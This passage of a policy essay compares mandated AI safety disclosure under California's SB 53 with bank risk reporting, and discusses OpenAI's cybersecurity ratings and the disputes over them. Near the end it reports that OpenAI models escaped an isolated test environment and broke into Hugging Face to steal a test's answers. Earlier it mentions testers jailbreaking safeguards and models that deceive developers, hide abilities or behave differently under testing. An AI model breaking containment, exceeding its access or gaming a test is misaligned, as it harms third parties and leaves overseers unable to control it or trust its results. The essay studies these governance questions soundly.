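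The reason for withholding reports from the public is clearest in biology. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers report whether a model can identify the most hazardous biological agents, explain how to make a pandemic pathogen, or suggest changes that would make one more dangerous. A national security official who reads such a report can ask for more tests or safeguards, but a terrorist could use the same report to choose a model. Developers often can't safely publish the details an expert would need to judge the danger.

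Private reporting could also be earlier and more candid. Officials who hear about a training run in advance have months to prepare, whereas a system card normally appears on the day of release. A developer worried about its reputation may tell an official about a near miss that it would not publish. Kolt and colleagues propose removing developers' names from some reports sent to competitors and experts, but officials would still see the names.

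SB 53 gives officials much less than this. They get no notice of upcoming training runs, and they hear about a near miss only if it counts as a critical safety incident. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer, because its signatories must describe their development plans.

### What official checking would need

Officials can't check much unless they understand the information they receive. Kolt and colleagues say that a government body would need to keep it secure, analyze it competently, have the legal power to respond, and be independent enough to do so impartially. They concede that governments will have to build these abilities, which will take time and talent. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits of AI, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

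Even competent officials would struggle with vague promises. If a framework says that a developer will "take appropriate steps" to test for biological risk, an official can confirm that it took some steps and learn almost nothing about whether the model is safe. SB 53 even allows a framework that promises nothing, as Wiener has conceded. Verification is worth much more when there is a minimum standard to check against, but then the government has to set some of the rules and may choose the wrong ones. Singer and colleagues' division of labor avoids this trade-off only as long as developers voluntarily write demanding frameworks.

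Confidential reports also make it hard to check the officials. If the Office of Emergency Services receives an alarming summary and does nothing, no customer, journalist or voter will know. When developers publish less and report more in confidence, the job of checking them moves from many outsiders, who may have little reason to act, to one office, which may have too few experts or be reluctant to confront an important local industry. Bank supervisors have checked confidential information for decades, and their record is the best available evidence on whether this trade-off is worthwhile.

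### Why legislators like disclosure and readers ignore it

The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) reject mandated disclosure altogether. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* surveys the evidence on loans, medical consent, online contracts, police warnings and many other areas where the law requires an expert party to inform an inexpert one. It concludes that disclosure regularly fails to improve people's decisions, and that where it seems to succeed, its costs generally exceed its benefits.

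They explain the popularity of mandated disclosure by what legislators want. A law often starts with a "trouble story", such as a family that lost its home after signing a loan it did not understand. Legislators feel they have to act, and disclosure looks cheap because the company pays for it. It also looks easy because the company and the customer are already talking to each other. Few people oppose it, and companies prefer it to harsher regulation. The US Senate voted 92 to 0 for the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which most later rules on consumer credit disclosure drew on. When disclosure fails, its supporters conclude that it needs better wording or more detail, and never count the failure against the method itself.

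SB 53 fits this account fairly well. Its first version passed the California Senate by 37 votes to 0, and the final version, which required less of developers, passed by 29 to 8. Some business groups did oppose it, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The evidence about readers is even less favorable to disclosure. One software company hid a promise of $1,000 in its license agreement, and nobody claimed the money until four months and 3,000 downloads later. In a study of online contracts by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, about one visitor in a thousand opened the terms, which averaged more than 2,000 words. The median visitor who opened them stayed for 29 seconds, long enough to read fewer than 150 words. People do little better when the subject is important to them.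 Patients who had just had their treatment carefully explained could commonly answer only a third to a half of simple questions about it.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider think better drafting won't solve this, because disclosure works only if lawmakers ask for the right facts, companies present them usefully, and readers find, understand and apply them. If each group had an independent 60% chance of success, disclosure would work about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Disclosures also compete for attention. A home buyer may receive 50 or more forms at a loan closing, so even an excellent form can go unread.

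Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence is mostly about ordinary people, such as patients and home buyers, making unfamiliar decisions, whereas SB 53's supporters are relying on journalists, competitors and researchers, including safety researchers who read system cards for a living. In response to this objection, Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), an essay for The Regulatory Review, that specialists can digest complex information and advise everyone else, but argue that good specialists replace mandated disclosure and don't need it to do their work.

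Specialists can judge some products without the maker's help. A car magazine, for example, can buy a car and drive it. An AI researcher can likewise test a model that is on sale, but can't test one that a developer uses only internally or find out which tests the developer ran before release. Specialists can judge those things only if someone gives them the information. The argument against disclosure is therefore weaker for frontier AI than for loans or medical consent, provided that the specialists exist and that someone acts on their advice.

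The essay drew several replies. One scholar in The Regulatory Review accused Ben-Shahar and Schneider of overreaching by ignoring many situations in which disclosure seems to work. They had found nutrition labels relatively successful, but doubted how much of the change in people's diets the labels had caused. Another reply there accepted that disclosure usually fails, but blamed governments that use it as a "fig leaf" for not regulating. Critics of SB 53 make much the same complaint.

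### What California gave up after the SB 1047 veto

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing catastrophes, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It would have required annual audits starting in 2026 and let the attorney general request the unredacted reports, according to the bill's official digest, reproduced by LegiPlex.

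Unlike a disclosure rule, a duty of care lets a court judge whether a developer's precautions were reasonable. Suppose a developer's framework promises to give each model one short biology quiz before release, the developer does so, and the model later helps someone make a weapon. The developer has kept its promise and told the truth about it, as SB 53 requires, but under SB 1047 the attorney general could have argued that no careful company would have relied on the quiz.

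Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organizations that had registered opposition. According to Linklaters' *A delicate balance*, he agreed that developers needed safety protocols but said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence and science. He also objected in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. SB 53 also applies mainly to the largest developers, so it did not fix this problem.

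SB 53 was stronger in the summer of 2025 than when Newsom signed it. The July version required independent audits from 2030. It also required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in a critical incident, according to the committee's July analysis. This was already weaker than SB 1047, which would have required them to have that ability. The final law requires neither the audits nor the disclosure. The legislature also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and took away the attorney general's power to adjust which companies the law covers.

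Senator Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the newspaper asked who had made each edit, Wiener's staff said they could not answer, so it is hard to tell which cuts corrected mistakes and which were concessions to industry.

Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) gives the sharpest version of the complaint that California settled for paperwork. It says the law requires companies to describe what they do but not to prove that it works, and that a similar law would have created the appearance of oversight at Chernobyl without preventing the accident. It also says that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and that nutrition labels have not solved obesity. These examples show that disclosure is not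 enough on its own, but they don't show that it has no effect, because nobody knows how bad either problem would have been without it. The article says disclosure can work when governments combine it with enforcement and performance standards, which is close to the case for official checking.

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that the governor had already vetoed SB 1047 and might well have vetoed a similar bill the next year. Thomas Woodside co-wrote the paper on responsible reporting, and his organization, the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53. He calls disclosure "evidence-generating policy" that can help legislators target later rules.

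This reply succeeds only if stronger rules follow. Ben-Shahar and Schneider warn that disclosure drives out better regulation, because legislators who have passed a disclosure law can say they have dealt with the problem. Events in California and New York partly support this. When New York gave up its ban on unreasonably risky models, the governor first proposed using California's exact wording, and legislators then won back a few stronger measures, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). California's weak law thus helped to weaken New York's. But Illinois started from the same model and added audits, and in a 2026 order Newsom asked agencies to consider mandatory verification, auditors based inside companies and kill switches. Disclosure has not stopped politicians from considering stronger rules, but two years after the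 veto, California still had neither compulsory audits nor a duty of care.

### How disclosure could do harm

Some critics think that disclosure laws can be worse than nothing. Their most familiar worry is that competitors can learn how a developer trains its models and attackers can learn which safeguards fail. Kolt and colleagues would limit what competitors learn by having incident reports describe what went wrong without giving the model's architecture, data or training methods. SB 53 allows redactions to address both problems. But the more a developer redacts, the less outsiders can do with what remains, and the developer choosing what to redact has something to lose from disclosure. During the debate over SB 1047, California's Chamber of Commerce said that no disclosure at all would be better than redactions that companies had to explain.

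In the United States, compulsory disclosure may also conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court gave governments some freedom to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertising. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of a state law that made large social media companies report how they defined and moderated hate speech, disinformation and other contested categories. The court thought those reports would probably force companies to express opinions on controversial subjects.

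A developer could argue that SB 53 does something similar when it requires the company to explain what it counts as a dangerous capability. The argument is weaker for release dates and test scores, which are plainly facts. The state could also answer that it has a stronger interest in preventing mass deaths than in learning how a website moderates political speech. If courts accept the distinction between facts and opinions, a law that requires specific test results may be legally safer than one that requires companies to give their views on risk. Outsiders could also compare test results more easily.

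The cost of compliance may protect the largest developers from competition. Suppose the documents cost $5 million a year to prepare, whatever the company's size. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year and 1% for one that earns $500 million. SB 53 requires only a few basic facts from smaller frontier developers, and its drafters raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million before it passed. This largely answers the objection about competition, but it means that companies whose models may be just as dangerous disclose much less.

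Mandatory disclosure may also discourage developers from looking for problems. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this drawback in their own proposal, noting that a company that must report its test results may prefer not to test rigorously. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell have shown that companies may learn more about their products' risks when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about bad news.

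The earlier example of safety scores can show why. Suppose a developer doesn't know its score, which is equally likely to be 1 or 5. Buyers assume a score of 3 for any developer that doesn't publish one, each point is worth $10 million in sales, and a test costs $5 million.

| Result of the test | Change in sales if disclosure is voluntary | Change in sales if disclosure is compulsory |
|---|---|---|
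| Score of 5 | +$20 million | +$20 million |
| Score of 1 | $0, because the developer stays silent | −$20 million |
| Average | +$10 million | $0 |
| Average after paying for the test | +$5 million | −$5 million |

The developer runs the test only if it can hide a bad result. Buyers then don't see some bad results, but the developer at least learns that its model is dangerous and can do something about it. If disclosure is compulsory, the developer doesn't test, so nobody finds out. This outcome depends on buyers being trusting. If they treated an untested model as a 1, the developer would gain an average of $20 million by testing and publishing, and would do so under either rule.

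Fear of lawsuits gives developers another reason not to test, because a bad result can become evidence against them. Kolt and colleagues suggest a legal safe harbor, so that taking part in the reporting scheme does not itself expose a company to liability. This would be narrower than the immunity in SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI backed, because victims could still sue for harm.

### Why banks may need secrets

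Some economists think secrecy has value in banking. Dang, Gorton and colleagues argue in *Banks as Secret Keepers* (2017) that people can use bank deposits as money because they know little about the bank's loans. If everyone could follow how the loans were doing, the value of deposits would rise and fall with the news, as share prices do, and nobody could be sure what a deposit would buy next week.

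The model has two savers and one company. The first saver has $100 now and will need $70 next year. The company needs $60 now for a project that has an 80% chance of paying $100 in two years and a 20% chance of paying nothing. The project is worth funding because its expected payment is $80, but funding it would leave the first saver with only $40 for next year. The second saver will have $100 next year and need $70 the year after.

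If the first saver buys shares in the project, he has to sell some next year. By then, expert investors can tell whether the project will succeed. If it is going to fail, his shares are worthless and he is $30 short.

A bank can protect the first saver. He deposits his $100, and the bank puts $60 into the project and keeps $40. Next year, the second saver deposits her $100, so the bank has $140 in cash. It pays the first saver the $70 he needs and has $70 left, which covers the second saver's need even if the project fails. If the project succeeds, each saver receives another $37.50. Each saver gets back $100 on average and is certain to have $70 when it is needed.

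The arrangement depends on the second saver not knowing how the project is going. If she knew it would fail, she would keep her $100 instead of depositing it and getting back $70. She will pay to investigate if

γ < (1 − λ)(k − z)

where γ is the cost of investigating, λ is the project's chance of success, k is the $70 that the first saver needs and z is the $40 that the bank kept in cash. Here the right-hand side is 0.2 × 30 = $6. If the bank's loans are so complicated that investigating them costs $10, she does not bother, and the bank can keep its promise. If a disclosure rule cuts the cost to $3, she will want to look. To stop her, the bank has to lend less or promise the first saver less than $70.

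Gorton and Ordoñez (2020) apply a similar idea to emergencies in *Fighting Crises with Secrecy*. When a central bank lends to troubled banks without naming them, depositors can't identify the weak ones, and their confidence in banks overall rises enough to prevent runs.

Both arguments count against Pillar 3, which is meant to make banks easier to investigate. But Dang and colleagues say they do not model bank runs or moral hazard, the temptation for bankers to take excessive risks with other people's money. Limiting such risks is the main purpose of Pillar 3, so their model includes a drawback of disclosure but not the benefit that might justify it. They think their theory helps explain why bank examiners keep their findings confidential, and they do not argue that banks should go unchecked.

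The argument applies poorly to AI developers, which do not issue money. A sound bank can fail if frightened depositors withdraw their savings, but losing customers does not make a model more dangerous. The nearest parallel is a security flaw that a developer has not yet fixed, because publishing it can lead to an attack. That risk justifies delaying publication until the flaw is fixed, but not keeping it secret permanently.

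### Where the three views part

| | Publication changes conduct | Publication needs official checking | Disclosure is the wrong tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | Fear of exposure and penalties for false statements keep developers mostly honest | Developers choose the tests and the wording, so someone with access to the evidence must check | Developers describe their precautions without proving that they work, and may test less if they must publish the results |
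| **Timing** | Outsiders can respond to each release, and developers can fix flaws found in competitors' models | Officials need private warning of training runs and near misses, before a system card would appear | A report does not stop a dangerous release, and early publication can help attackers |
| **Understanding** | Journalists, researchers and competitors can interpret the documents for everyone else | Officials and selected experts need details that developers can't safely publish | Most readers ignore disclosures, and good specialists can work without a mandate |
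| **Reason and means to act** | Customers, investors, employees and courts can make carelessness expensive | Outside pressure is too uncertain, so someone with legal power must be able to step in | Outsiders have little reason to act, and in banking they may cause a run when they do |
| **Role of officials** | Require publication and punish lies | Verify what developers report and act on it | Set safety duties directly, or inspect companies in confidence |

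## Whether companies report their risks accurately

A company can make itself look safer than it is without lying, by choosing what to measure, report and emphasize. For example, it may pick the method that gives the lowest risk figure, or take measurements when conditions are favorable. This is strategic presentation, and it falls within the rules or at their edge. Supporters of disclosure expect the fear of exposure to limit it, but supporters of official checking do not.

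Banks provide a good test of the disagreement. Basel II let the largest banks measure many of their own risks, and economists have since compared those measurements with the banks' later losses.

### What a lower risk weight is worth

Suppose a bank has $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of loans. At an average risk weight of 50%, its risk-weighted assets are $50 billion and its capital ratio is 4/50, or 8%, the basic minimum. The bank then adjusts its internal model, which lowers the average risk weight to 35%. Risk-weighted assets fall to $35 billion and the ratio rises to 4/35, or 11.4%, even though the borrowers are the same and as likely to default as before.

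A small change in a model that few outsiders can inspect let the bank report a capital ratio of 11.4% with $1.7 billion less capital than it would have needed at the old risk weight. Alternatively, the bank can now make $43 billion of similar new loans and still meet the minimum.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) found that German banks benefited in this way. Germany introduced Basel II in 2007, and its large banks moved their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time, as the supervisor approved each model. For a while, the same firm could therefore owe money to one bank under the new rules and to another under the old ones. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default within a year, but the estimate affected a bank's required capital only under the new rules.

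For the same firm in the same year, banks' estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower when they were used to set capital requirements. That cut the capital required for a typical loan by 12.5% to 17.5%. Behn and colleagues also calculated that using actual default rates instead of the banks' own estimates would have raised required capital for the loans under the new rules by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

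The banks charged higher interest rates on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests that the understatement was not an honest mistake. Their loan officers seem to have known about risks that the reported figures left out. The understatement was also larger where the rules gave a bank more discretion. However, Behn and colleagues found no sudden drop in the estimated risk when an existing loan moved to the new rules. The understatement was worst in loans that banks made after the reform. The new incentive made the models less accurate for new borrowers, so nobody had to alter an old figure.

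Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in the United States. They used confidential data on syndicated loans, which several banks share, to compare the risk that different banks reported for the same loan in the same quarter. Their sample had 15 banks and almost 15,000 loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. Their estimates of the chance of default were up to one percentage point lower, enough to raise the capital ratio on a typical loan portfolio by up to a third, for example from 9% to 12%. The gap was concentrated in loans to private companies, about which supervisors and investors can find less information elsewhere.

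Plosser and Santos also compared each bank with itself over time, in case some banks were simply more optimistic than others, and the link with capital remained. Poorly capitalized banks' risk estimates also explained less of the variation in the interest rates on their loans, which suggests that these banks put less of what they knew into the estimates.

Bias explains only some of the disagreement between banks. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compared nine large US banks and found that their estimates for the same loans differed substantially, but that only a few banks were systematically high or low. Whether or not bias is the cause, one bank may look safer to an investor than another only because its model gave lower numbers.

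### Trading losses that banks did not predict

Value at risk is easier to check than a default estimate because the bank's actual gain or loss is known the next day. A bank that reports a value at risk of $10 million at the 99% level expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank that reports accurately should average 0.63 of these breaches per quarter. The expected rate is the same for cautious and reckless banks, because a reckless bank should report a higher value at risk.

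Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted breaches at some of the largest banks in the United States, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013. Across 497 quarterly observations, the banks averaged 0.54 breaches each per quarter, close to the expected number. But the average was only 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, rose to 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and fell to 0.15 afterwards.

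Markets were volatile during the crisis, so a rise in breaches doesn't by itself show that banks were understating their risks. Begley and colleagues therefore looked at which banks had the breaches. After allowing for events that hit every bank at once, they found that a bank whose equity capital fell by one standard deviation had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, more than double the average. The effect was stronger at banks with large trading businesses and when the whole financial system was under stress, so the figures were least reliable when outsiders most needed them.

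A bank in trouble might also have worse models, and Begley and colleagues used a quirk of the Basel rules to separate the two explanations. A bank's capital requirement for trading risk was its ten-day value at risk multiplied by at least three. A bank with no more than four breaches in the past year was in a "green" zone and faced no penalty. A fifth breach moved it into a "yellow" zone, which brought closer scrutiny and a multiplier that rose towards four with further breaches. A bank just inside the yellow zone had already incurred much of the penalty, so it had less to lose from more breaches than a bank still trying to stay green. Banks just over the line had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it. Their models might have been slightly worse, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

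The penalty was also weak. Suppose a bank's true value at risk is $100 million, so it should hold three times that, or $300 million, in capital. If it reports $50 million, it holds $150 million. If it is caught and the multiplier rises to the maximum of four, it still holds only $200 million. Unless the supervisor makes it fix the model, the bank holds less capital by understating its risk and getting caught than by reporting accurately.

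A bank may not have to break any rule to report less risk. In hand-collected data, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported risk varied systematically with the simulation method a bank chose, the period over which it measured losses and how much past data it used. For example, a bank that uses only the past year of calm prices will usually report less risk than one whose data include a crash. They also found that banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods.

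### Why the figures were still useful

The economist Philippe Jorion reached a much more favorable conclusion in 2002, finding that the value at risk that eight large US commercial banks published from 1994 to 2000 predicted how much their trading income would vary in the next quarter. Liu, Ryan and Tan (2004), in *How Banks’ Value-at-Risk Disclosures Predict their Total and Priced Risk*, found the same for 17 banks from 1997 to 2002. The figures predicted better at technically sophisticated banks, and they improved over time. They also helped predict how much a bank's share price would move, although trading was only part of its business.

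These findings don't contradict those of Begley and colleagues, because the two kinds of study test different things. Jorion tested whether higher value-at-risk figures came before larger swings in income. A bank that reported half its true value at risk every quarter would pass that test but fail the one based on breaches. The studies also cover different periods, and both of the favorable ones end years before the financial crisis.

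The findings of a third study, by Berkowitz and O'Brien, fall between those of the other two. According to Liu and colleagues, it used daily trading results, visible only to regulators, from six large US banks. The banks usually overstated their value at risk, but the figures could be too low in abnormal periods such as the 1998 hedge fund crisis. The figures also predicted trading results no better than a simple forecast based on past results.

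Outsiders can therefore learn something from self-reported risk figures in ordinary times, even though the company producing them has a stake in the result. The figures are least trustworthy when the company is weak and an honest figure would hurt it most.

### Lehman Brothers and Repo 105

Most of these banks gained from misreporting their figures because supervisors used them to set capital requirements. Lehman Brothers, the US investment bank that failed in September 2008, did it mainly to impress outsiders. In mid-2007, investors and analysts began demanding that investment banks cut their leverage, the ratio of their assets to their owners' equity. High leverage could lead to a credit downgrade, which would have cost Lehman money immediately.

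The straightforward remedy was to sell assets, but Lehman held a great deal of property and corporate debt that it could sell only at a large loss, and selling at low prices might have made investors doubt the values it had put on its other assets. According to the *Report of Examiner Anton R. Valukas*, from Lehman's bankruptcy, the bank relied increasingly on an accounting device called Repo 105.

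In an ordinary repo, a bank hands over securities in exchange for cash and promises to buy them back a few days later. This is in effect a short loan, and the securities stay on the bank's balance sheet. In a Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash. It used the extra securities to justify recording the deal as a sale, so the securities left its balance sheet. Lehman then used the cash to pay off other debts, which made its assets and debts look smaller on the day it reported them. It later borrowed more money to buy the securities back, usually seven to ten days after the deal began.

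Valukas illustrates the effect with a simplified balance sheet, using figures similar to the real ones. In it, Lehman has $450 billion of net assets (total assets minus certain low-risk items) and $27 billion of equity, so its net leverage is 450/27, or 16.7. If Lehman moves $50 billion of securities off the balance sheet and repays debt with the cash it receives, the ratio falls to 400/27, or 14.8.

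| End of quarter | Securities moved | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, usually treated a 0.1 change in this ratio as material. Repo 105 changed it by 1.7 to 1.9. It also cost more than an ordinary repo, and staff admitted to Valukas that its main purpose was to meet balance-sheet targets. In April 2008, one executive who wanted less of it called it "another drug we r on". Lehman could not find a US law firm that would approve the accounting, so it ran the deals through London on the opinion of an English firm. Lehman had capped its use of these deals at $25 billion, but exceeded the cap by about $25 billion in each of the last two quarters.

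Readers of Lehman's accounts could not have discovered any of this. Its board, the rating agencies and its regulators did not know about the deals either. When analysts asked how Lehman was reducing its leverage, the chief financial officer promised "a great amount of transparency on the balance sheet" and talked about selling assets. Valukas did not decide whether the deals complied with the accounting standard, but he thought a court could find Lehman's reports materially misleading either way, because Lehman had kept the practice secret.

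The outside pressure had some effect. Even without Repo 105, Lehman's net leverage fell from 17.8 to 13.9 in six months. But investors believed it had fallen to 12.1, and Lehman hid the difference because investors were watching that number so closely. If customers and investors begin to judge AI developers by a published test result, developers will have a stronger reason to improve the model, but also to improve the result without improving the model.

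### How an AI developer grades itself

A bank has to calculate value at risk to a standard set by someone else, even if it chooses the model. An AI developer has much more freedom, because it decides which dangers to test for, chooses the tests, sets the scores that count as dangerous, and interprets the results.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers a coding model released that February, shows each of these choices. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model is High for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyberattacks on a large scale. No single test measures that, so OpenAI uses three substitutes: professional-level hacking puzzles, a public set of real flaws in web applications, and simulated attacks on a network that OpenAI built. According to the system card, a model that does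 well on all three still might not be High, because the tests leave out much of what makes a real attack hard.

A model's rating also depends on where the developer sets the cutoff. OpenAI had decided that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, fell short of High because it was not consistent enough. On the web-application test, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, the old model scored 87% and the new one 90%. OpenAI ran only 34 of the test's 40 challenges because it had technical trouble with the rest. None of this looks dishonest, but an outsider could not have known in advance whether 87% or 90% would count as High, and a developer that wanted a different rating could easily have justified one.

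In this case OpenAI chose the more alarming answer. It rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity, a first for its models, while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable. It also published results that made its safeguards look weak. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, needed only about ten hours to find a single prompt that could get past them, though the prompt often took repeated attempts. Other testers found six techniques that each worked on every one of six forbidden requests. A company that cared only about appearances would have left these results out. As with the rating, it was up to OpenAI to decide whether the six techniques were a reason to delay the release, and it decided they were not.

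Even an honest test result may mislead, because models often recognize that they are being tested and may behave differently in real use.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The High rating led to the first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53. OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards when a model rated High for cybersecurity is in heavy use inside the company. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages research. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Failing to do so would violate SB 53 even if the model was not dangerous.

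OpenAI replied that its critics had misread the framework. It had already written in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every High model in internal use needed the safeguards. It explained there that it had meant to require them only for High models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work on their own for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and a spokesperson said the company was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

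This defense depends on a second judgment, about the model's long-range autonomy, that outsiders can't check. OpenAI admitted in the same document that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The spokesperson added that internal experts had confirmed the conclusion. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not be sure, because an earlier and weaker model had topped international rankings for completing tasks independently. It also argued that a company with an unclear rule should clarify it before a release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

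OpenAI was monitoring how its staff used the model, but only after the fact, and it said that this would not be adequate for the formal report it writes when internal safeguards are required. The matter therefore depended almost entirely on what the framework meant.

California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. When Nolan covered the dispute again in July, she did not mention any ruling by a court or an official.

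Disclosure partly worked in this case. OpenAI had published both its promise and an account of what it had done, and within five days of the release an outside group had compared them and found a possible gap. In bank discipline, this is called monitoring. But OpenAI also got to interpret its own rule, and it announced its interpretation in the same document that reported the result. A bank supervisor would probably not accept a similar explanation from a bank that said, after a bad quarter, how it had always meant to define value at risk.

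### Whether OpenAI's models had become "Critical"

A more serious version of the argument began in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI had previously said it was treating GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity.

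*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several safety experts thought the attack met the definition of Critical. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. If a model does, OpenAI promises in its framework to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

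Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that on a plain reading the models met OpenAI's definition of Critical. They had worked alone over a weekend, tried different routes into Hugging Face and chained together several previously unknown flaws. But he conceded that OpenAI could disagree, because the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the models had used any of the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it considered the models Critical, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

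OpenAI had argued in February that the extra internal safeguards were unnecessary for models without long-range autonomy. The attack also weakened that argument, because the July models had reportedly operated by themselves for days. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now.

By late August OpenAI had applied the Critical label to a different model, the upcoming Astra, which it said might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI paused some of its internal work on Astra until it could add stronger security controls, and said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

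This is the best evidence so far that a developer will report a result that hurts it. If OpenAI had followed the pattern of the weak banks, it would probably have found a reason to rate Astra High rather than Critical. But it announced the result soon after a public attack, when many people were already asking about that exact threshold and another escape would have been much harder to explain, so it may be less candid in a quieter year. OpenAI also paused only some internal work, which is less than the halt to development it had promised, and its announcement did not make clear whether the July models had been Critical too. California claims that OpenAI has also disclosed only some of its incidents.

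### Changing the framework

A developer can avoid failing its own safety standard by changing it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades leading AI companies, found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as their models approached certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. If a developer drops such a promise, it may only have to report a test result that would once have stopped a project.

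OpenAI said in February that it would rewrite the disputed passage on internal safeguards to match its own reading. The change would make the rule clearer but narrower than its critics had understood it to be. SB 53 lets a developer make such a change without anyone's approval. German banks, by contrast, needed their supervisor's approval before using a new risk model, and they still understated their risks.

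A revision to a company's framework can weaken a promise while improving disclosure. Version 3 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, came with a new kind of report on the company's activities as a whole, including models it uses only internally. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), goes well beyond what SB 53 requires developers to publish. Anthropic expects to issue one every three to six months.

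In the report, Anthropic rates the risk that its models will sabotage its own or another organization's work as "very low but not negligible", and gives the same rating to the risk that they will help someone make known types of chemical or biological weapons. It rates the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risk from new types of weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic concludes that its work to date passes a cost-benefit test for society.

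These ratings come with about a hundred pages of reasoning, far more than a bank publishes about a single figure, but a reader who disagrees has no number to compare with later events. Anthropic also assesses its risk in two ways. It estimates how much danger its models add to what other developers' models already create, and how much danger there would be if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. The first measure can stay low as Anthropic's models become more dangerous, if competitors' models do too. Anthropic avoids part of this problem by reporting both, but a developer that wanted to look safe could report only the first.

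### What later events can check

The bank studies predict that companies will slant their figures most when accurate ones would hurt them most. A bank is in that position when it is short of capital, and an AI developer is when its model comes close to a threshold that would require costly safeguards or a pause. Both disputes about OpenAI arose at such a threshold, which fits the prediction. But two disputes at one company can't establish it, and OpenAI may sincerely have believed its own reading in February. Plosser and Santos had stronger evidence because they could compare 15 banks' opinions of the same loans. A similar study of AI would need several developers to rate the same model for the same danger.

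The comparison with banks does not hold for what happens after a company misreports its risk. Economists caught the banks because the banks eventually made losses. If a bank says its losses will exceed its value at risk on 1% of days, but the true figure is 5%, it will have about 12.5 breaches in a year of 250 trading days instead of the expected 2.5. A supervisor can therefore see within months that something is wrong.

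Suppose that five AI developers each put the chance of causing a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 per year, and that the true chance is again five times as high, or 1 in 200. Over ten years, or 50 developer-years, the probability of seeing no catastrophe is 0.999^50, or 95%, if the developers are right, and 0.995^50, or 78%, if they are wrong. Because a decade without a catastrophe is likely in both cases, outsiders would learn very little from it about whether to believe the developers. They would find it even harder to disprove a risk estimate given in words such as "very low".

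Events can check some of the smaller claims behind such an estimate, for example that a developer's test environment is secure, that its safeguards resist misuse or that a model can't work alone for long. The attack on Hugging Face showed that OpenAI's containment had failed, much as a trading loss shows that a bank's model was wrong. The UK institute's ten hours of work tested OpenAI's safeguards before anyone was hurt. Outsiders learn from failures like these only if they hear about them, and a developer that has understated its risk has a reason not to disclose them.

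## Whether incidents are reported early enough to prevent harm

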